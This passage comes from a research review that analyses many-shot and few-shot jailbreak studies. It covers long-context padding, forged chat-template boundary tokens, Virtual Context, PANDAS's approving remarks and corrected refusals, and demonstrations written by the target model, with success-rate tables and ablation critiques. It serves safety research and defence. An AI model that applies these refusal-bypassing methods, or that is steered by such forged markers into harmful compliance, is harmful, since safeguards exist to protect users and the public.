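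OLMo's developers publish intermediate versions of the model, which made it possible to follow the effect of training more closely. After supervised fine-tuning, benign examples made harmful compliance more likely, with a β₂ of 0.09. The effect disappeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and did not return after reinforcement learning. The order of the stages differs from Kim's result, where vulnerability to safe examples appeared after instruction tuning, but in both cases the effect of benign examples depended on how developers had trained the model.

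Harmless examples also weakened attacks on models that accept images as well as text. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) found that attacks succeeded more often when a larger share of the examples was harmful. This held for all the models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5.

### Long text about the request's own subject

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, replaced the demonstrations with harmless, educational passages on subjects related to the harmful request. A language model wrote the passages, which were not supposed to contain the answer, and the researchers combined them with the request. They used 80 requests from HarmBench and measured how often the target model did not refuse and how often a trained classifier judged that it had carried out the harmful request (the ASR).

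Adding the text raised the ASR from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 23.7% to 42.5% on Qwen 2.5 7B. On Gemini 2.0 Flash it rose only from 23% to 29%, or about five more successful requests. Mistral 7B refused less often as the text got longer, but its ASR fell from 58% to 54.5%. Shah and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model stopped refusing but also became worse at the task.

These results are stronger evidence than Kim's that harmless text can weaken refusals, because the prompts contained no persona instruction. But the effect on Llama 8B was much smaller when the researchers replaced the related passages with unrelated web-page code, so the results don't show that length alone is responsible. The researchers nevertheless describe context length itself as a primary cause.

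The position of the request also made a large difference. In prompts of about 20,000 tokens, the attack worked best with the request at the beginning. On Llama 8B, both the ASR and the rate of non-refusal fell steadily as the request moved towards the end. Qwen 7B refused least when the request was in the middle, but its ASR was lowest there, perhaps because the model overlooked the request. A web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o was likewise easier to attack when the harmful goal came first.

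Shah and colleagues suggest that safety training mostly shows models a harmful request followed immediately by a refusal, so a long passage after the request is unfamiliar to them. This explanation doesn't apply to many-shot attacks, which normally put the request last. The haystack attack may therefore exploit a different weakness.

Its comparison with many-shot jailbreaking is hard to interpret because the many-shot attack was a weak baseline on Mistral and Qwen, where it did worse than plain requests. It succeeded 12.5% of the time on Mistral, against 58% for plain requests, and 22.5% on Qwen, slightly below the rate for plain requests. The harmless text did better than harmful demonstrations on Llama, Qwen and Mistral, but worse on Gemini, at 29% against 50%. Shah and colleagues don't say how many demonstrations they used.

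They also compared long text with repeated short attempts, using the same total number of input tokens for both. At every token budget, adding some text worked better than using all the tokens on plain requests. Resampling is still a strong alternative. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each unmodified request and obtained harmful answers to half of the requests, as scored by a model judge. The haystack calculation doesn't include the work of writing the passages, which an attacker could do once and reuse.

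### Loss of safety behaviour without examples

Long text unrelated to the request can also change how often models refuse. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave AI agents harmful tasks with simulated tools and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, which consisted of random tokens, fiction, encyclopaedia articles or other task descriptions. With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% as the padding grew, to about 10% according to the abstract but only by half according to the main text. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate.

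Models that refused less often did not necessarily cause more harm. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast failed even the harmless tasks, and GPT-4.1-nano's score on them had fallen from 80% to 40%. Researchers who count only refusals could mistake this general breakdown for a successful jailbreak.

*LongGuard* (2026) tried to separate the effect of length from that of dilution, the shrinking share of unsafe text in a growing input. When harmless filler was added, the share of unsafe inputs caught by guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, fell from 76% at about 250 tokens to 25% at 32,000. When the unsafe text was repeated instead, which lengthened the input without diluting it, the figure fell only from about 85% to 67%. Dilution therefore lowered detection more than length did. The experiment shows that harmless text can weaken a safety check without teaching it anything by example,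 though a chat model may behave differently.

Real conversations mix the two effects. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that the share of safe responses fell to roughly 45% by the eleventh turn. By then, the context was longer and contained the model's own earlier unsafe answers, which could act as demonstrations. The researchers caution that accumulated context may not be the only cause, since later messages that look harmless can be indirect attempts at a harmful aim.

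*Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested a safety instruction in the system prompt against jailbreak prompts with increasing amounts of padding. The instruction became less effective as the padding grew, and eventually the model did worse than with the same padding and no instruction. Defences that changed the model's internal activations at every token remained effective at all the lengths tested. At least some of the loss of protection with long prompts therefore comes from written instructions losing their influence, which can happen without harmful examples.

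## Ablations of special-token injection in few-shot attacks

On Llama 3.1 8B, Ackerman and Panickssery found that many-shot prompts with the model's real role tags worked better than prompts with invented ones. A year earlier, Zheng, Pang and colleagues had used a similar idea for the few-shot attack in *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*. They focused mainly on open models with context windows of 8,192 tokens or less, which have no room for hundreds of long demonstrations. Their attack combines special tokens with an automated choice of demonstrations, and their ablations measure how much each adds.

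### The boundary-token hypothesis

A chat template puts a boundary token between the user's message and the assistant's answer. During fine-tuning, this token comes just before the answers the model learns to give. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the model therefore treats the token as a cue to start answering, even when it appears inside the user's text. If harmful material follows the token in every demonstration, the model may also pick up that pattern through in-context learning and continue it.

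The method has three parts:

- **A pool of demonstrations.** Mistral 7B, a model with weaker safety training, answered the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench.
- **Inserted boundary tokens.** The researchers added the target model's own boundary tokens to the demonstrations.
- **Automated selection.** A search program swapped demonstrations in and out of the prompt and kept a change if it made a compliant opening more probable.

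The search needs the target model's output probabilities but not its weights. When the search was combined with special tokens, a successful attack on Llama 2 took 88 queries on average. The search has an advantage over the tokens because it uses feedback from the target to adapt the prompt to each request.

### Separate and combined effects

The table shows the ASR with each combination of components, as judged by a model based on Llama Guard. The Llama figures are averages over three runs. All tests used the same 50 AdvBench requests.

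| Model and number of shots | Neither | Tokens only | Selection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 1 shot | 40% | 60% | 64% | 84% |
| GPT-4, 2 shots | 44% | 58% | 70% | 86% |
| Llama 2 7B, 8 shots | 0% | 25% | 0% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B, 32 shots | 7% | 9% | 13% | 80% |

On GPT-4 with one shot, the token added 20 percentage points, selection added 24, and the two together added 44. The combined gain equals the sum of the separate gains partly by luck. With only 50 requests, and treating the four conditions as independent samples, chance alone could make them differ by about 25 points.

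The GPT-4 experiment is also a poor test of the hypothesis, because Zheng and colleagues did not know that model's boundary tokens. They tried markers from public chat templates and chose one that made the harmful answer more probable. This marker was a closing tag that already ended each demonstration elsewhere in the prompt, so it may have helped by making the layout clearer.

The prompt also contained a jailbreak template from earlier work that explicitly told the model to comply. This probably explains much of the 40% success rate without either component. Wei and colleagues, who used only demonstrations, needed ten demonstrations to reach 46% on GPT-4.

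On Llama 2, the two components had a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Selection alone never succeeded and tokens alone succeeded in 24.7% of runs, but the combination almost always worked. The paper's headline figures, 38% for tokens alone and 96% for both, are the shares of requests for which at least one of three runs succeeded. If every request had the same 24.7% chance in each run, tokens alone would have succeeded at least once on about 57% of requests. The lower figure of 38% suggests that the tokens worked repeatedly on some requests and rarely on others.

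On Llama 3, injecting special tokens alone made almost no difference. The success rate was between 8% and 9% with 8, 16 or 32 shots, compared with 7% for 32 plain demonstrations. A keyword check found almost no successes in any of these conditions, so the 7–9% may consist largely of refusals that the model judge misclassified as successes. With selection added, the rate rose from 24% at 8 shots to 71% at 16 and 80% at 32.

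Zheng and colleagues also tested OpenChat 3.5, Starling 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which were easier to attack. On these models, either component alone brought the success rate close to 100%.

All these patterns could arise if each component multiplies the odds of a harmful answer. On a very resistant model, one component alone may leave the success rate near zero, so both will seem necessary. On a weak model, one component alone may bring the rate close to 100%, so the other can add little. On models in between, the gains will look roughly additive.

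The Llama 2 figures are compatible with this. With tokens present, selection raised the odds of success about sixtyfold. It could have had the same effect without tokens and still produced no successes in 150 attempts if the plain attack's true success rate was below about 1 in 3,000. The ablation therefore shows that the attack needed both components to succeed often, but not that one changes how the other works. Measuring the NLL of the same harmful answers in all four conditions would help determine whether it does.

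### Leakage, response length and other requests

The demonstrations and test requests came from AdvBench, so a demonstration could have given away part of the answer. Zheng and colleagues always removed the target request from the pool and, as a further check, filtered out demonstrations that resembled it according to a text-similarity measure. On Llama 2 with eight shots, the filter lowered the success rate from 38% to 30% for special tokens alone and from 96% to 94% with selection. The GPT-4 tests used the filter throughout. Most harmful answers also bore little resemblance to any demonstration in the prompt, so copying does not explain the results.

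Response length mattered more for the special tokens. The main tests cut off each response after 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words. When the researchers allowed 512 tokens, the success rate for special tokens alone fell from 38% to 14%, while the combined attack reached 100%. The keyword rate for special tokens alone also fell, from 38% to 18%, which suggests that some responses began by complying and later turned into refusals. With the similarity filter on, the rate for the longer responses was 22%, higher than without it. There is no obvious reason for the filter to help an attacker, so differences of this size are probably noise.

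The contrast was even greater on HarmBench, where the published rates are multiples of 0.5%, which implies about 200 requests. Tokens alone succeeded 1% of the time without the filter and 3% with it, while tokens with selection succeeded about 90% of the time in both cases. The combined attack is therefore effective on more than the original 50 requests, but there is little evidence that the tokens work on HarmBench without selection.

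Shorter demonstrations raised the success rate. With demonstrations of about 64 tokens each, eight shots with special tokens but no selection succeeded on 88% of the AdvBench requests. The success rate for special tokens alone on Llama 2 with eight shots therefore ranged from 1% to 88%, depending on the requests, the permitted response length and the demonstrations.

The short demonstrations also let Zheng and colleagues compare their method with a plain attack, without special tokens or selection, at up to 64 shots. The plain attack failed completely at 8, 16 and 32 shots, then succeeded 92% of the time at 64. They conclude that their method needs only an eighth as many shots. But 64 demonstrations of 64 tokens take up about 4,096 tokens, Llama 2's entire context window, and Kim and colleagues saw success rates on some models jump near that limit. The sudden rise may therefore reflect a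 full window as well as the extra demonstrations.

The failures at lower shot counts are also hard to reconcile with Wei and colleagues' 58% success rate on Llama 2 with ten plain demonstrations. Truncation by a small context window may explain the same failure in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, but it can't explain the failures here, because eight short demonstrations fit easily. Zheng and colleagues used their own demonstrations because Wei and colleagues had not published theirs, and the difference in content may explain the different results.

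### Does the model need its own token?

The best evidence for the boundary-token hypothesis comes from tests with other tokens substituted for the correct one. Zheng and colleagues kept the automated selection but replaced Llama 2's boundary token, which precedes the assistant's answers in training, with the marker that opens a user's turn in the same template. The success rate was 6% with that marker and zero with Qwen's boundary tokens, compared with at least 94% with the correct token. Repeating an unusual string through the prompt is therefore not enough, and neither is repeating an arbitrary marker from the model's own template.

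This test doesn't show whether the model responds to the marker's text or to a reserved token in its vocabulary. Llama 2 spells out its turn markers in ordinary characters, whereas many newer models reserve a single token for each. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, distinguished between these possibilities on newer models. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads, such as a tool's output. The hidden text included forged template markers, and the attack succeeded if the agent called the tool the attacker had named.

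The researchers kept the text identical and changed only whether the software encoded the markers as reserved tokens or as strings of ordinary word pieces. Ordinary pieces make the input longer, so the researchers also ran a control that kept the reserved tokens and added the same number of extra tokens elsewhere. Compared with this control, ordinary pieces lowered the success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points on models from the Llama 3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS families.

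On Qwen3 8B the drop was only 8 points, because the model could infer from the text that a new turn had begun. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed its reasoning, the drop grew to 50 points. In every pair of instruction-tuned and base models they compared, the tuned version had the stronger preference for reserved markers. This fits the idea that the tokens gain their influence during chat training.

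*ChatInject* (2025), another study of prompt injection, found that an invented conversation in plain text succeeded 13.8% of the time on average, and that adding the target model's template markup raised this to 45.6%. This comparison is closer in form to a many-shot attack, but the markup changed both the text and the token encoding. Both studies measured whether an agent followed planted instructions, not whether reserved tokens overcome a refusal to answer a harmful question, so their support for the hypothesis is indirect.

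### The method at 128 shots

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025), in *PANDAS*, extended the attack to as many as 128 shots as a baseline for their own attack. They tested five newer open models on the same 50 AdvBench requests, used Llama-Guard-3 as the judge, and counted a request as broken if any of three attempts succeeded. Each cell of the table shows the ASR of the plain many-shot attack on the left and the ASR with tokens and selection on the right.

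| Model | 8 shots | 32 shots | 64 shots | 128 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% → 2% | 34% → 32% | 48% → 58% | 42% → 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4% → 4% | 6% → 6% | 8% → 6% | 8% → 8% |
| GLM-4 9B | 38% → 38% | 48% → 40% | 38% → 40% | 34% → 40% |
| OpenChat 3.6 8B | 64% → 52% | 56% → 56% | 64% → 82% | – |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0% → 0% | 2% → 6% | – | – |

(The dashes mark lengths that the models could not handle.)

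The additions helped on Llama 3.1 only at 64 shots or more. Even at 128 shots, the 18-point improvement is nine requests out of 50, which is about the margin of error for two independent samples of that size. The 18-point gain on OpenChat at 64 shots is no more certain, and the method did worse than the plain attack on that model at 8 shots.

These gains are far smaller than those in the original study. At 32 shots, special tokens and selection had raised the average success rate on Llama 3 from 7% to 80%, but they made no difference on Llama 3.1. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 against such attacks may partly explain this. But Ma and colleagues also changed the attack in several ways, so the comparison is not a clean test of whether the original attack generalises.

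They reused the original study's tokens for models whose older versions had appeared in it and used Llama 2's boundary token for the others, without identifying the best tokens for each new model. GLM-4 and OLMo 2 therefore received a marker from another developer's template. Foreign tokens didn't work on Llama 2 in the original ablation, so the weak results on these two models are expected under the hypothesis.

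The searches also had different objectives. Zheng and colleagues looked for demonstrations that made a compliant opening more probable, whereas Ma and colleagues describe a search that made the usual opening of a refusal less probable. Both teams used the same number of search steps, but a prompt with 128 demonstrations has sixteen times as many places to fill as one with eight, so the search could revisit each place far less often. Longer prompts may have gained less from selection for that reason alone.

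Wrong tokens are a less likely explanation for the failure on Qwen 2.5, which kept the chat format of the earlier version. Refusal may not have been the main obstacle on this model. Measured by keyword matching, the plain attack succeeded on 36% to 60% of the requests, depending on the number of shots. When Ma and colleagues read the responses, they found that many contained no explicit refusal but were harmless text loosely related to the request. An attack that only makes refusals less likely would do little to make such responses harmful.

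Ma and colleagues did not test tokens and selection separately, so their results cannot show which produced the gain on Llama 3.1. The extension also started from a plain attack that already worked on nearly half the requests at 64 shots. A component that replaces missing demonstrations would naturally add less when the prompt already contains many.

### Virtual Context

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Context*, tried a special token without any demonstrations. They put the token that separates user input from model output inside the user's message, followed by the opening of a compliant answer, so that the model would treat this opening as its own words and continue it. The method relies on the same boundary as the few-shot attack, but it doesn't need the model to learn a pattern from examples.

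The researchers added this method to four existing jailbreaks and tested it with 104 AdvBench requests on five models, using a keyword check to measure success. The average success rate across the models rose by 18 to 55 percentage points, depending on the jailbreak. Used alone, the method raised the average from 1% to 55%.

Zhou and colleagues measured both the success rate and how often the response started with the intended affirmative opening. The table compares the two measures on GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, before and after the addition.

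| Existing jailbreak | GPT-4: success | GPT-4: intended opening | Llama 2: success | Llama 2: intended opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 0% → 74% | 0% → 7% | 7% → 39% | 0% → 76% |
| Evolved prompt | 19% → 84% | 0% → 0% | 18% → 83% | 0% → 100% |
| Nested fiction | 13% → 69% | 0% → 2% | 15% → 85% | 0% → 100% |
| Prompt rewritten by a model | 27% → 75% | 17% → 46% | 14% → 73% | 11% → 71% |

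The intended opening appeared much less often on GPT-4 than on Llama 2. Zhou and colleagues offer two reasons. They did not know the special tokens of OpenAI's newer models, so they used GPT-2's, and the longer jailbreaks may have drawn the model's attention away from the token.

However, the method's success rates were not generally lower on GPT models. Used alone, it reached 74% on GPT-3.5, the highest rate of any model, and 43% on GPT-4, compared with 50% on Llama 2. GPT-4's responses to three of the four combined attacks almost never began as planned, yet those attacks succeeded 69% to 84% of the time. Something other than the proposed mechanism must account for most of that increase.

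The keyword check may explain part of the result, since it would count a confused or irrelevant answer as a success. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because a separate harmfulness score for GPT-4 also rose with all four jailbreaks, in one case from 1.0 to 3.95 on a five-point scale. The disguised request text in the published example prompt is another possible cause, since such a disguise can get past safety training without any special token. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the disguise improves the results, but say further experiments confirmed that the invented opening is the core of the method. They give no figures for those experiments. An ablation would have to remove only the token and keep both the disguise and the compliant opening.

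The addition also weakened some strong attacks. The nested-fiction jailbreak's success rate fell from 90% to 67% on GPT-3.5 and from 77% to 60% on Vicuna. Hosted services pose a further difficulty for attackers because the provider may remove special tokens from user input or wrap the message in its own template. *MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) retested Virtual Context on such services and found it less effective than expected.

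## Ablations of how demonstrations are worded and chosen

Whereas special tokens change the markup of an invented dialogue, other refinements change what the speakers say or which exchanges the prompt includes. PANDAS, which Ma and colleagues compared with a special-token baseline, adds approving remarks after answers, shows the user correcting a refusal, and chooses a mix of topics to suit the request.

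The results differ greatly between two versions of the paper. In the February 2025 preprint, the plain many-shot attack with 64 shots succeeded on 45.0% of AdvBench requests on Llama 3.1 8B, and PANDAS succeeded on 74.2%. The final version, which Ma and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July, uses a new set of demonstrations called ManyHarm and reports 85.2% for the plain attack and 93.5% for PANDAS.

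### Why the three changes might help

The approving remarks are based on the idea that a jailbreak succeeds when a prompt creates a conflict between two behaviors the model learned in training, following instructions and avoiding harm. Adding compliant answers to the prompt strengthens the tendency to follow instructions. A remark in which the invented user thanks the assistant might strengthen it too, while adding only a few tokens instead of a whole demonstration.

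In a corrected refusal, the assistant first declines, the user complains that the answer was inadequate, and the assistant then complies. Earlier research on harmless tasks such as mathematics found that examples of a mistake and its correction can help a model avoid the mistake, and here the refusal is the mistake. However, the correction itself may not matter, because in one of the paper's defence tests, a refusal with no correction failed to weaken the plain attack when its format matched the demonstrations.

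The third change is to the mix of demonstration topics, which Anil and colleagues had chosen at random. Ma and colleagues asked whether some mixtures work better than others. For each target model and each topic of request, they searched for the best proportions of ManyHarm's 12 topics using Bayesian optimisation, a method for tuning something that is slow to test. During the search, they saved time by looking only at the first token of each response, which often reveals a refusal.

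On Llama 3.1, the search produced mixtures that covered many topics but leaned towards regulated goods and sexual content, although the requests ranged from cybercrime to misinformation. The search therefore did more than match demonstrations to the subject of the request. Ma and colleagues do not describe a separate set of requests for the search, so they may have tuned the mixtures on the final test requests.

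### Results on five models

Ma and colleagues tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on all 520 AdvBench requests and 400 from HarmBench. As in their tests of special tokens, they used the same judge and counted a request as a success if any of three attempts worked. They drew new demonstrations for each attempt. The table shows the ASR reported in the paper's final version for the plain attack (left) and PANDAS (right), with 64 shots, or 32 on OLMo 2.

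| Model | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2% → 93.5% | 75.0% → 84.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.6% → 18.1% | 39.0% → 49.5% |
| GLM-4 9B | 35.4% → 49.6% | 53.3% → 69.3% |
| OpenChat 3.6 8B | 97.1% → 99.2% | 91.3% → 97.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 31.4% → 57.9% | 24.5% → 49.8% |

PANDAS beat the plain attack on every model. There was little room for improvement on OpenChat, but on OLMo 2 the success rate nearly doubled or more than doubled. The researchers ran no comprehensive tests on commercial models, partly because long prompts are expensive.

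The revision also changed the results for the baseline that combines special tokens with automated selection. On OLMo 2 at 32 shots, the preprint had shown almost no gain from this baseline, but in the revision it raised the attack success rate on 50 AdvBench requests from 28% to 54%, two points below PANDAS. The preprint's weak result had seemed to support the boundary-token hypothesis, because the token came from another developer's template. The newer result removes that support, although the automated selection of demonstrations could have produced the gain by itself.

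### What each component adds

The ablation covers only Llama 3.1 8B. These are the final version's success rates:

| Components added | AdvBench, 64 shots | AdvBench, 128 | AdvBench, 256 | HarmBench, 64 shots | HarmBench, 128 | HarmBench, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 86.0% | 86.2% | 75.0% | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| Approval | 93.3% | 93.9% | 92.1% | 79.8% | 79.5% | 73.3% |
| Corrected refusal | 86.0% | 86.2% | 86.4% | 76.3% | 70.8% | 66.5% |
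| Topic mix | 87.1% | 87.9% | 87.5% | 76.3% | 72.5% | 66.3% |
| Approval and corrected refusal | 93.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% | 81.5% | 81.5% | 74.3% |
| All three | 93.5% | 94.4% | 94.6% | 84.8% | 82.3% | 76.5% |

On AdvBench, approval accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the plain attack. With 64 shots, the plain attack failed on 77 of the 520 requests. Approval reduced that number to 35, and adding the other two components reduced it to 34. A corrected refusal alone succeeded on four more requests than the plain attack, and the topic mix alone succeeded on ten more, but gains that small could easily be due to chance.

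Counting a request as a success if any of three attempts works also shrinks differences near the top of the scale. If every request had the same chance of success on each attempt, 85.2% over three attempts would mean 47% per attempt, and 93.3% would mean 59%. Approval would then add about 12 points to a single attempt, compared with 8 points in the published figures. Real requests differ in difficulty, so these per-attempt figures are only illustrations.

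The topic mix and the corrected refusal matter somewhat more on HarmBench. At 64 shots, adding approval made the attack succeed on 19 more of the 400 requests, and adding the other two components as well made it succeed on another 20. The topic mix raised the success rate by 3.3 percentage points when added to the other two components, but by only 1.3 when added to the plain attack. Ma and colleagues did not test the topic mix with approval alone or with a corrected refusal alone, so we can't tell which pairing matters.

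In the preprint, no component dominated. At 64 shots, the three separate additions gave 52.1%, 46.9% and 53.3%, compared with 45.0% for the plain attack. These gains add up to 17.3 points, whereas the three components together gained 29.2. Taken alone, this looks like synergy, but the other comparisons don't bear it out:

| Version and benchmark | Shots | Sum of separate gains | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
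| Preprint, AdvBench | 32 | 33.9 | 29.4 |
| Preprint, AdvBench | 64 | 17.3 | 29.2 |
| Preprint, AdvBench | 128 | 16.2 | 15.8 |
| Final, AdvBench | 64 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Final, AdvBench | 128 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| Final, AdvBench | 256 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Final, HarmBench | 64 | 7.3 | 9.8 |
| Final, HarmBench | 128 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Final, HarmBench | 256 | 8.0 | 10.5 |

The gain from combining the components is sometimes larger than the sum of their separate gains and sometimes smaller. The largest excess, 11.9 points in the preprint, is about the size of the margin of error if one treats the five conditions behind it as independent samples. The components help, approval most reliably, but the results don't consistently show that they reinforce one another.

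### The change in the plain attack

Between the two versions, the success rate of the plain attack on AdvBench rose by 40 points at 64 shots, a larger gain than any component produced in either version. The two versions used the same model and benchmark but prepared the prompts differently.

ManyHarm contains 2,400 question-answer pairs written by uncensored models and edited by hand. Every question begins the same way, every answer is a list of instructions, and Llama-Guard-3 classifies all of them as unsafe. Ma and colleagues also reworded the benchmark requests to match the form of ManyHarm's questions.

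A plausible explanation is that a model continues the pattern more readily when the real request looks like the ones before it. Without demonstrations in the prompt, Llama 3.1 complied with only 0.2% of the reworded AdvBench requests, so if the rewording helped, it must have done so in combination with the demonstrations. But the content, length and style of the demonstrations may have changed along with their format, so neither version isolates the cause. A direct test would give the model the same demonstrations twice, once with the request reworded and once with it unchanged.

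The change also makes the ablation harder to interpret. Approval might have less effect when the demonstrations are inconsistent, or the other components might have more effect because they compensate for weak demonstrations. Averaging the results from the preprint and the final version would mean little because they measure the components against very different baselines.

### Longer prompts and lower success

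Anil and colleagues found that the attack on Claude 2.0 kept improving as they added shots, but PANDAS often did not. In the preprint, the plain attack on Llama 3.1 succeeded on only three fewer requests at 128 shots than at 64, and the final version shows no such drop on AdvBench. On HarmBench, however, the plain attack's success rate fell from 75.0% at 64 shots to 66.0% at 256, and that of PANDAS fell from 84.8% to 76.5%. On GLM-4, PANDAS peaked at 50.6% on AdvBench with 32 shots and fell to 34.4% with 256.

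The researchers suggest that the decline may occur because small models make poor use of distant text, or because developers trained the newer models against many-shot prompts of a particular length. Running the same prompts on larger models from the same families would test the first idea. The second is harder to check without knowing the training data. A full context window is probably not the cause. The researchers aimed for answers of no more than about 200 tokens, so 256 demonstrations should take up less than half of a 128,000-token window.

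A falling success rate is also compatible with the power law for the NLL, because the two measures can diverge, as they did in Kim and colleagues' tests on the same Llama model. Ma and colleagues did not measure the NLL, so their results show that longer prompts can be less effective in practice, but not that the demonstrations stopped having an effect.

### Placement, judges and copyright

Ma and colleagues tried placing the approving remarks and corrected refusals at the first demonstrations, the last, all of them or a random subset. They reported the placement that scored highest at 256 shots on the 50-request subset, whereas the plain attack involved no equivalent choice.

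Picking the best of four noisy results makes a method look better than it is. If the four placements were equally good, with a true success rate of 90%, the best of four independent tests on 50 requests would overstate that rate by about 4 points on average. Testing all four on the same requests would reduce this bias. PANDAS also used the chosen placement on HarmBench, where the bias should be small, and still gained about 10 points on Llama 3.1.

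*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) objects to this practice more broadly, because ablations usually serve to justify the chosen parameters and rarely report which requests each variant succeeds on. Two attacks may have the same best success rate even though one works in almost any form and the other works only in the form its designers chose. Results for all four PANDAS placements would show which kind of attack PANDAS is.

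The Llama-Guard-3 and keyword results differed most on Qwen 2.5. At 256 shots on AdvBench, PANDAS raised the keyword measure from 13.1% to 47.1%, but the Llama-Guard-3 measure only from 12.3% to 19.8%. As in the preprint, Qwen often wrote something harmless instead of refusing openly, so most of the increase in the keyword measure did not come from harmful answers.

The topic search may have contributed to this gap. It rewarded mixtures that avoided the usual opening of a refusal, which is closer to what the keyword check measures than to harm. The two are nearly the same on a model that refuses openly, but on Qwen such a search could favour demonstrations that only change how the model declines. An ablation on Qwen would show whether it did.

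A quarter of HarmBench's requests concern copyrighted material, and most models readily comply with them. Ma and colleagues left copyright out of the topic search because the plain attack already succeeded on nearly all such requests. They also cite copyright to explain why the best PANDAS success rates were higher on HarmBench than on AdvBench, by 30.9 points on Qwen and 19.9 on GLM-4.

Copyright can explain only about half of that difference. Suppose that every copyright request succeeded. The rate on the remaining three-quarters of HarmBench would then be

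(ASR − 25%) / 0.75.

Qwen's best result falls from 50.8% to 34.3%, still 14.5 points above its best result on AdvBench. On GLM-4, the remaining difference is 10.1 points. If some copyright requests failed, the other HarmBench requests must have succeeded more often, and the unexplained difference would be larger.

Copyright requests also dilute the measured effect of the components. On Llama 3.1 at 64 shots, PANDAS gained 9.8 points across all 400 requests. If all of that gain came from the 300 requests on other subjects, the gain on those requests was 13 points.

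### Learning a pattern and learning a behaviour

The topic search in PANDAS and the earlier search by Zheng and colleagues both judge demonstrations by how the response is likely to begin. A compliant opening does not guarantee a harmful answer, and *Self-Instruct Few-Shot Jailbreaking* (Hua and Wei, 2025) treats the two as separate problems. It uses "pattern learning" for the model picking up a sequence of tokens that leads to a chosen opening, and "behaviour learning" for the model picking up from the demonstrations what should follow.

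They induced the pattern by repeating a short sequence after the request, made up of the target model's own boundary tokens and the opening word. They measured the effect by the perplexity of the opening, which is the exponential of the average NLL per token and equals 1 when the model is certain of the text. On Llama 2, the opening had a perplexity of 814 without the repeated sequence, 7.6 with it, and 1.4 with twice as many repetitions. The average probability per token therefore rose from about 0.1% to 13% and then 71%.

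These prompts contained no demonstrations, and Llama 2 gave harmful answers in 0% of responses with the repeated sequence and 0.3% with twice as many repetitions. In Hua and Wei's examples, the model produced the opening and then refused, or just kept repeating the sequence. Adding eight selected demonstrations to the longer sequence raised the rate to 36.1%.

On Llama 3, the longer sequence worked on its own in 15.5% of responses, and adding eight demonstrations raised that to 30.8% while lowering the perplexity of the opening by less than 2%. This is good evidence for the distinction, since the opening was already nearly certain and the demonstrations could not have acted mainly by making it more likely.

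All the prompts also contained an instruction that framed the request as hypothetical. That instruction alone succeeded in 71.6% of responses on OpenChat 3.6, 4.9% on Llama 3.1 and none on Llama 2. The experiments therefore measure how much patterns and demonstrations improve an existing jailbreak, which had little room to improve on OpenChat.

### Demonstrations written by the target model

Hua and Wei had each target model write its own demonstrations by supplying the start of a compliant answer for it to continue, which an attacker can do only with control over the model's full input. Zheng and colleagues had instead taken demonstrations from a more compliant model. Hua and Wei argue that a model imitates text more easily when it already assigns that text a high probability.

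The results mostly support them. On Llama 2, with the shorter sequence and eight demonstrations, the model's own examples succeeded in 13.8% of responses, compared with 7.4% for examples from Qwen 2.5 and 8.5% for examples from Starling. With only two demonstrations, however, Qwen's examples succeeded more often than Llama 2's own (13.8% against 9.9%). On Starling, eight examples from Llama 2 succeeded in 82.5% of responses, while Starling's own averaged 72.0% over four runs of the search.

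Hua and Wei also tried discarding the Starling examples to which Llama 2 assigned low probability. A moderate filter raised the success rate at eight shots from 8.5% to 11.5%, but a stricter one raised it only to 9.4%. They attribute the drop to a loss of diversity. It may also be noise, since rerunning the search in a comparable test changed the rate by one or two points.

Kim and colleagues suggested that public demonstrations might fail because they are too familiar to the target model. Hua and Wei's theory appears to imply the opposite, but unfamiliar content can still be written in a style to which the model assigns high probability. A model's own new answers combine unfamiliar content with a high-probability style, and neither study varied the two separately.

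### What the selection method adds

The third part of the method is a greedy search that builds the prompt one demonstration at a time. At each step, it adds the candidate that most lowers the perplexity of the opening, given the demonstrations already chosen. Zheng and colleagues' random search instead starts from a full set.

The table compares the methods with the shorter repeated sequence, using demonstrations that each target model wrote itself. The first figure in each cell is the share of all responses that succeeded, and the second is the share of the 50 AdvBench requests for which at least one of 16 responses succeeded.

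| Demonstrations | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 2.4% / 34% | 6.3% / 54% |
| Eight at random | 0.3% / 4% | 3.4% / 28% | 32.1% / 86% |
| Eight by random search | 0.9% / 6% | 9.6% / 48% | 37.0% / 90% |
| Eight by greedy search | 13.8% / 62% | 16.9% / 70% | 51.9% / 96% |

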